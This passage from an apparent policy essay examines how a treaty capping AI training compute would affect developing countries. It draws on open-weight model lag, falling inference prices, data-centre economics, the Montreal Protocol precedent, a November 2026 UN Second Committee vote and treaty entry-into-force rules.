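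A training cap also does not limit the compute used to run models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Companies that could not use their chips for larger training runs could use more of them to run models. With identical models, a leader with 1.5 million H100s could run about 1,500 times as many copies as a latecomer with 1,000. The leader could also get more out of each copy by letting it compute for longer. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees that this often seems more efficient, on tasks where it works, than extra training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts.

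A tax on AI use could give poorer states some of the income from it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, with the revenue going to the country where people use the model. At a rate of 10 per cent, a country whose consumers spent a hypothetical $50 million a year on foreign AI services would collect $5 million. The tax would not change where the chips are located, and suppliers might pass it on to consumers. Irwin and colleagues also list unsolved problems, including models that users host themselves and a possible veto by the leading AI powers. Token counts also vary by language, so a flat rate could charge some speakers more for the same sentence.

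### The lag of open-weight models

Differences in training compute overstate differences in capability. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released about six months later, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 1/86 as much as Grok 4. The scores have margins of error several points wide and the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but Grok 4 is clearly not close to 86 times as capable.

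For states that use models rather than train them, the delay before a comparable open-weight model appears is more informative. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The delay varies by skill. It was about seven months on a test using photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier estimated the cyber delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

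A lag of a few months can still make a large practical difference. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's browser. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest closed models did on about 20 of the tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so paying customers would not get the same performance.

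The lag compares Chinese developers with American ones, so it doesn't cover states far from the frontier. Even a free model needs chips to run on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a state without them usually has to choose between running a limited model on ordinary servers and sending data to a foreign provider. It argues that restrictions on open weights would deepen this dependency, and proposes putting safeguards in the hardware.

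A cap at 10²⁶ FLOP would probably shorten the lag, because open-weight models could keep improving while the largest closed models did not. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, far below that cap. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would have forbidden all of them. New open-weight models would then have to come from better algorithms, and a state that relied on free downloads would lose its main source of better models.

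Not everyone wants the lag to shrink. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. It also regards the open release of dangerous models as an irreversible risk. A treaty that addressed this risk might restrict publishing models as well as training them. A government with neither its own developers nor reliable access to closed models would lose more from the limits on publication than from the cap on training.

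### The price of a given capability

Falling prices also bring older capabilities within reach of poorer users, but estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI once found that they fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score a model had to reach. For example, matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) counted the tokens that models used to complete each test, since newer models often use more, and found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that prices fell 13-fold a year.

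Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Zhu's index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The faster estimates mostly follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. Zhu compared list prices across the whole range of models and adjusted them for ability, so the index tracks the average offer more closely than the best bargain. It excludes private discounts, which could make the real decline faster.

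The two measures also differ on whole tasks, because a newer model may cost less per token but use more tokens to finish the job. Zhu's data did not establish that the price of a completed task fell, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they cannot refute that estimate.

A ministry that spends $1 million a year running an AI tutor could get the same quality for about $6,000 a year after two years if prices fell 13-fold a year. At Zhu's rate, it would pay $360,000. The ministry would have to keep switching models to get either saving, because suppliers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale, and prices for the same model fell only about 7 per cent a year.

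A cap could slow these savings. Zhu attributes the whole decline to new models that offer more ability at similar prices, and a cap would stop some of those models from appearing. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell about 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models in their main science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so the largest savings come on abilities that were recently at the frontier. But Gundlach and colleagues also attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, which developers could still use below a fixed threshold.

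Cheaper models do not close the gap in access to the best models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. A bank that wants the best available model keeps paying as much as before, even though a clinic can buy last year's ability for less each year.

### Why cheap electricity is rarely enough

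A poor state with cheap electricity might hope to narrow the gap by hosting chips and selling computation abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, examines this with a trade model of 85 countries. In the model, each country produces computation from electricity, chips and buildings, up to its capacity. Network delay and distrust between governments raise the effective price for foreign customers.

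Chips account for about 90 per cent of production costs and their price is much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. Electricity costs differ by about 7 cents per GPU-hour among the twenty cheapest producers. A local operator whose cost of capital is ten percentage points above that of a large cloud company from a rich country pays about 29 cents more per GPU-hour, four times what it could save on electricity. When Lokshin adds a premium for distrust, developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

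Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model, yet it has only 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and has attracted almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil rank in the middle on cost and attract the most such investment among developing economies. Lokshin concludes that buyers and investors care more about enforceable data rules, stable regulation, dependable power contracts and good relations between governments than about low costs. A distrust premium is much harder to measure than a power bill, so the near-total loss of exports is less certain than the narrow range of production costs.

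There are exceptions. Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs in a $4 billion project, and GZERO Media (2026) describes the appeal of Trinidad and Tobago as a site for training data centres. Data centres that answer users' questions need to be near those users, but training can take place far away, so reliable power and land matter more than location. A cap on large training runs would therefore reduce demand for the kind of data centre that a remote, energy-rich country is best placed to host.

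A treaty might also help such a country because foreign buyers and chip suppliers would have less reason to worry about secret training or resale if international inspectors already visited its data centres. Inspectors could not lower the interest rate on its loans, though, or make its courts protect a customer's data.

### Treaty terms that narrow or preserve the gap

A compute limit narrows the gap if it stops the leaders immediately, lets latecomers buy chips up to the limit, and either retires existing stronger models or gives others access to them. It preserves the gap if the leaders keep those models while the limit falls, or if enforcement keeps chips from latecomers that are still far below the limit.

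The two treaty drafts described earlier differ on existing models. Miotti and Wasil's draft would ban possession of them, which would remove the incumbents' advantage. MIRI's draft would let people keep using them, which would preserve that advantage as the threshold fell. Publishing the models' weights would spread the benefit, but many supporters of a cap would refuse to take that risk.

The effect of licences is harder to judge. Suppose that in the toy example the leaders get licences to exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and the latecomer never does. If licensing slows the leaders' growth from fivefold to twofold a year, their runs are about 90 times the size of the latecomer's when it reaches that limit, compared with more than 4,000 times in an unlimited race. On these figures, the ratio would stay lower than in the race for about 25 years, even though the rule was plainly unfair. If licensing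 does not slow the leaders at all, the ratio is higher than in the race from the day the latecomer reaches the limit. A government far from the frontier should therefore ask both whether its own developers could ever get a licence and how much licensing would slow the companies that already have one.

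## Whether these states have leverage over where the line falls

A government can get better terms in a treaty only if the states that want the treaty need its signature. Its leverage depends on how much its absence would hurt them. If a compute threshold would work just as well without Malawi, those states do not have to offer Malawi anything, even if it refuses to sign.

Treaty supporters have no reason to concede more to a state than the damage they expect if it stays out, or more than it would cost them to prevent that damage without its consent, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Gulf state outside the treaty could host forbidden training runs, and that supporters would pay up to $2 billion to prevent them. If supporters could also prevent the runs by giving up $200 million in chip sales, the state could not expect concessions worth more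 than $200 million. It would get even less if everyone knew that staying out would hurt it badly.

### The Montreal Protocol

Developing countries used this kind of leverage successfully in negotiations over the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Rich countries used most CFCs, and the treaty required them to halve their consumption of the main ones by the end of the 1990s.

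A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone, could delay the controls for ten years as long as it stayed below that amount. Americans were using roughly four times as much. India and China still refused to join. Both expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerators, and the substitutes for CFCs were expensive and came from a few Western companies. The two countries wanted finance and technology before they would accept any limit.

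Their refusal mattered because both countries already made CFCs and could have made far more. The chemistry was decades old, so they did not need a foreign supplier's permission. Their combined population was about 1.9 billion, so at the treaty's limit of 0.3 kilograms per head they would have used about 570,000 tonnes a year, around half of world use in 1986. Outside the treaty, that limit would not have applied, and their growth could have cancelled out much of the reduction in Europe and North America.

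In London in 1990, the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. It began with $160 million for three years and could grow by another $80 million if more countries joined, a provision written with India and China in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Donors have since contributed more than $4 billion.

Supporters could also punish states that stayed out, because the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. This was a serious threat to South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, but a much weaker one to India and China, whose factories could sell to huge home markets. In the terms used above, *D* was large and no cheap *S* was available.

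Few states can make their own advanced AI chips, as China could make its own CFCs. China can, but India, Brazil and the Emirates buy theirs, mostly from American companies. If these buyers stayed out of the treaty, a supplier that supported it could limit the damage by refusing to sell them chips. Nobody could have limited China's CFC production that way.

The two cases are more alike in timing. India and China used few CFCs per head in 1990, but other governments feared how many they would use later. Better algorithms could likewise let a cluster too small to matter today reach a forbidden capability within a few years. A state whose absence does no harm when a treaty opens for signature could then become a serious gap in it, so supporters who plan decades ahead have a reason to recruit such states early.

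### The Second Committee vote of November 2026

Developing countries' most obvious asset at the UN is their number. The Group of 77 has 134 members, and all but Palestine can vote in the General Assembly. If those 133 voted together, they could pass any resolution, even one that needed two thirds of the Assembly's 193 members.

A vote on 24 November 2026 suggests how hard it would be to hold these states together on AI. The UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, considered a Russian draft on the UN's role in governing the technology. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, called for wider access for developing nations and excluded military uses. It also dealt with support for the UN's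 scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Published accounts of the draft mention no limit on training.

The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a separate trade resolution, so it may have repeated that figure by mistake. The General Assembly's plenary was due to consider the draft in December.

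Press reports name only some of the voters. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune (2026), and Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua were co-sponsors along with Belarus. Paraguay voted against and Zambia abstained. All of these states except Belarus belong to the G77.

The vote totals show that the split extended well beyond these few states. Russia, Belarus and Mexico supported the draft from outside the G77, so at most 76 of the group's 133 voting members voted for it. The other 57 states outside the group cannot account for all 57 votes against and 42 abstentions, so at least 42 G77 members must have opposed the draft or abstained, although it repeated much of what the group had been asking for.

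The G77 is usually more united. In the same round of voting, the committee approved a text on international trade and development by 134 votes to three. A similar text passed by 129 votes to two in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. The G77 drafts such trade texts jointly, whereas the AI draft came from Russia, which isn't a member. China's AI resolution of July 2024 also won much more support, from 140 states, according to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

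Russia's sponsorship probably put some governments off, but others had more specific reservations. According to EconoTimes, Zambia said that developing countries had no secured funding to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. A government could therefore share the group's aims but doubt that this text would advance them.

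The opponents also had different objections. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada, speaking for Australia and New Zealand as well, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, on behalf of the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. Ireland probably meant the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the Assembly may decide at that review whether to continue the panel's and the Dialogue's terms of reference.

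Europe had welcomed both bodies when the Assembly created them in August 2025. Denmark, speaking for the EU, called the consensus a "strong signal" that the UN remained relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Rich countries also do not oppose every UN text on digital technology. In the committee's 2025 vote on information technology for development, only Argentina and the United States voted against and Israel abstained, United Nations records show. European states would probably have voted for a different AI text. A bloc that wanted influence over a treaty would need some of their votes, since many of the states calling for control of frontier AI are European.

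A larger majority would not have bound anyone. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate told the Assembly that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

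That refusal also limits these states' leverage, because if Washington does not want a compute treaty, no developing country can hurt it by staying out of one. For now they have leverage mainly over governments such as Norway's and Finland's, which want broad support for international control but have no authority over the American companies at the frontier.

### The nuclear ban treaty

A majority of states can write a binding treaty without the great powers. In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons; the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans its members from developing, testing, possessing or using nuclear weapons, and it took effect in January 2021 after 50 states had ratified it. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, and none has joined.

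The treaty's supporters say it makes nuclear weapons less acceptable, much as earlier treaties did with landmines, and can discourage banks and pension funds from investing in the companies that make them. But it has not led any state to dismantle a warhead. Most of its members had already renounced nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A compute cap adopted by 122 states without frontier developers would have the same weakness, because every member would comply from the first day without stopping any large training run. These states could set the threshold anywhere because it would not restrict any frontier developer. In September 2026, Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, Jahangir and Hendrix reported. Every state would have a vote on its text, but the United States and China would still decide for themselves whether to sign.

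A treaty that those two wrote alone could stop the largest training runs, but other governments might see it as an agreement between the leaders to protect their position. That lack of legitimacy would matter if the leaders needed voluntary help. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, are important trading and data-centre hubs. If their customs officers did not look for smuggled chips, the treaty's inspectors would have a harder job.

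It is unclear how much the leaders would concede to avoid this. They could threaten an uncooperative hub with export controls, and such hubs depend heavily on trade. Legitimacy would matter more to the leaders if enforcement relied on reports from many countries. Most governments' approval would make little practical difference if the leaders enforced the treaty by watching a few dozen large data centres.

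### Entry-into-force rules

Most treaties take effect only when enough states have ratified them, and the threshold determines which states can block a treaty by not ratifying. The Montreal Protocol needed ratifications from 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. That threshold made the United States and western Europe almost indispensable and allowed the treaty to take effect without India or China.

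A similar rule based on computing power would be even more lopsided. The United States has about three quarters of the capacity of the largest known AI clusters, so it could bring the treaty into force with any ten small states, and no group of states could do so without it.

A list of named states would spread this power more widely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 listed states have ratified it. The list was based on nuclear reactors, including small research ones, so it gave Bangladesh, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo the same formal power as Russia to block the treaty. A comparable list for AI might include every country with AI chips in a public cloud. In October 2023 it would have included 11 G77 members besides China, among them India, Singapore and South Africa.

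India's part in the test-ban negotiations shows the limits of this power, because India helped to keep the treaty out of force but did not get the timetable for nuclear disarmament it wanted. The nuclear powers refused the timetable, and India also objected to being on the list of states that had to ratify the treaty. When India blocked consensus in Geneva, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. India has never signed, and the treaty has still not taken effect because India and several other listed states, including the United States, have not ratified it.

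Anyone drafting a compute treaty would know this history. Supporters who feared a catastrophe within a few years would probably choose a rule that let the treaty take effect without reluctant states, and many would be content to start with just the United States and China. The treaty proposal by Scholefield and colleagues names no other state as essential.

### Data centres outside the treaty

A state that stays out could also undermine the treaty by hosting training runs that the treaty forbids. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with lighter rules, and an AI developer might do something similar. But the developer would need tens of thousands of chips in the host country, and moving those is harder than changing a ship's registration.

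A host state's leverage depends as much on who owns a data centre as on where it is. If the United States joined a treaty, it could order Microsoft to obey the treaty's compute cap in Johannesburg as well as in Virginia. A host would have leverage only if the data centre's owner, or the customer renting it, was beyond the reach of the treaty's members. A state-owned company in Abu Dhabi would be much harder for them to control than an American cloud region in South Africa.

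Chips already delivered give a state more leverage in negotiations than chips on order. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days without another delivery from abroad. The chips would wear out and need replacing, but better algorithms would partly make up for their age. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then two years later the same cluster could match the capability of the 58-day run in about six days.

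Suppliers can reduce this leverage by attaching conditions to chip sales. A contract could require the buyer to accept inspections or allow the seller to stop maintenance and software support after a forbidden training run. The terms on which a state buys chips today may therefore affect its ability to bargain over a future threshold more than its speeches at the UN do.

### Minerals and energy

Several G77 members supply materials that the electronics industry needs. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in 2025 and later introduced quotas, and the price more than doubled. This showed that a poor state can affect a world market, but most cobalt goes into batteries and metal alloys, and AI chips contain very little of it.

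To use its minerals as leverage, an exporter would have to threaten to stop selling them, because staying out of a treaty does not withhold them. If it carried out the threat, it would lose income that it may need more than its customers need the mineral. Buyers can use stockpiles, look for substitutes or open mines elsewhere. Much of the refining is done in China, so China would share any leverage that African or Latin American mines created.

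A shortage of minerals or electricity would also put pressure on the wrong people. It would hurt companies that want to build more data centres, while people who want to limit frontier training might welcome it. A country with copper or spare hydroelectric power can use it to bargain for investment or local processing, but it has much less to offer someone who wants fewer large training runs. The exception is a leading AI state that wants both a treaty and a growing AI industry, which might grant a mineral supplier better treaty terms to keep the supply secure.

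The United States has begun to secure these supplies through Pax Silica, the pact that India joined in February 2026. CircleID's essay describes it as covering everything from critical minerals and energy to AI infrastructure and logistics. Such agreements could weaken the G77's bargaining position, because if Washington can make separate deals with the few states whose resources it most needs, those states have less reason to hold out for terms that would also help the others.

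### Competition between the United States and China

The United States and China both want developing countries to use their technology, and a government can use that rivalry to bargain with both. India has done this with some success, and neither country appears to have made it choose between them. India joined the American pact and signed a separate AI partnership with the United States on the same day. Nine months later, it voted with China for Russia's resolution.

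This competition makes a country's support more valuable to the two powers while they are still rivals. A compute treaty would require them to agree, and after that they would have less reason to compete for the vote of a country like Zambia. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and both then pressed their allies to join.

Rivalry between the United States and China also affects a host's access to chips, and it gives the host the most leverage when the treaty is least likely to work. If China stayed outside the treaty, an uncooperative host could buy from Huawei when American companies refused to sell, and the effects of the host's absence would be much harder to contain. But China could then exceed the cap itself, and the treaty would have failed at its main task. If both powers joined, they could cut off the host's supply together.

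A serious accident could change how much leverage these states have. Major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on AI governance. After a catastrophe, the United States might want a treaty, which would give other states' signatures a value they do not have now. Or it might be in too much of a hurry to negotiate with more than a hundred governments, and impose its own terms for selling chips instead.

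### Concessions on the threshold, exemptions and money

India and China did not get a more generous limit on CFCs by staying out of the Montreal Protocol. When its members created the fund in 1990, they also replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out. Rich countries had until 2000, and developing countries kept their ten-year delay. New evidence about the ozone hole and the arrival of substitutes led members to tighten the limit, while India's and China's leverage helped determine who would pay and how much time poorer countries would get.

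A compute treaty could easily copy the fund, but copying an exemption like the 0.3-kilogram rule would be much harder. Suppose each country could use 10¹⁷ FLOP of training compute per inhabitant per year. Barbados would have less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, and Malawi about 2 × 10²⁴. India would have about 1.4 × 10²⁶, enough for a single run above a worldwide cap of 10²⁶. Supporters of a cap fear that one such run could cause a disaster.

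They would probably be more willing to relax the administrative duties. For example, a poorer state might get ten years before it had to register small clusters, or be allowed to report once a year while the United States reported four times. Such exemptions would help a university in Nairobi without making any dangerous training run legal.

Small states have occasionally changed the main number in an international agreement. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change commits governments to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Small island states, including Barbados, had campaigned for years for the lower figure. They emit so little that staying out of the agreement would hardly have affected the climate, so they relied on scientific evidence, moral standing and alliances with richer countries. But the figure they won is a shared goal, and each government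 still sets its own emissions target. A compute cap would immediately stop particular companies from doing something they had planned, so their governments would resist it much harder.

Developing countries gained lasting influence over the later limits on CFCs. The original Montreal Protocol let its members tighten the controls by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority represented at least half of total consumption. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced the consumption test with a requirement that the two thirds include a majority of the developing countries covered by the special terms and a majority of the other members. Members vote only if consensus fails, and the result binds even those that voted against it. Since the amendment took effect in 1992, neither bloc has been able to change the schedule without substantial support from the other.

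The same rule would suit a body that revises a compute threshold. States without frontier developers could block a reduction that covered their own laboratories, or an increase that suited only the leaders. This would address the critics' fear that the leaders would control every revision. Safety advocates would worry about delay, because an urgent reduction would need the approval of dozens of governments. They might accept a compromise that let a technical committee lower the threshold for six months, after which the full membership would have to confirm or cancel the change.

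A double majority would not help much if the bloc were easy to divide. Critics have long accused Japan of using aid to win small states' votes in the International Whaling Commission, an accusation Japan denied. A leading AI power could offer cheap chips to a few dozen governments before an important vote. The split over Russia's resolution suggests the power would not have to win over the whole group.

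### States that could do more

The United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states have money, energy and a growing number of chips, so staying out of a treaty could weaken it more than the absence of almost any other state far from the frontier. But they depend on American hardware. They would get the best terms by negotiating after a large cluster was running and before it needed replacing. They might also ask for a licence for one national developer, which would not help the rest of the G77.

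**India** has more engineers than the Gulf and a much larger market. Chesterman points out that companies make many of the decisive choices about frontier AI, but that states keep formidable powers over markets and infrastructure. India could bar companies from selling models there unless they followed safety rules it had helped write. An American developer might ignore such a ban from Malawi but would think carefully about losing access to 1.4 billion people. A ban would hurt Indian users too, so the threat would be more credible if an open-weight or domestic model could replace the foreign one.

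Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria also have large markets, and they could gain more by setting a common condition than by acting separately. African governments could likewise negotiate chip purchases and data-centre contracts as a region. A supplier would lose more by refusing 50 countries than by refusing Kenya alone, although Africa's small share of AI compute limits the loss. Such a coalition would be strongest if its members agreed in advance on two or three demands, such as seats on the revision body and a funded quota of compute.

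Kenya and Barbados have no comparable economic power, but they have diplomats who have brought other governments together on AI. They could propose the double-majority rule while the treaty was still a draft, when the leading states would give up little by including it. They would still need support from states whose absence would weaken the treaty. India would be the most valuable ally, but it has accepted a separate deal before, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India but no other state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
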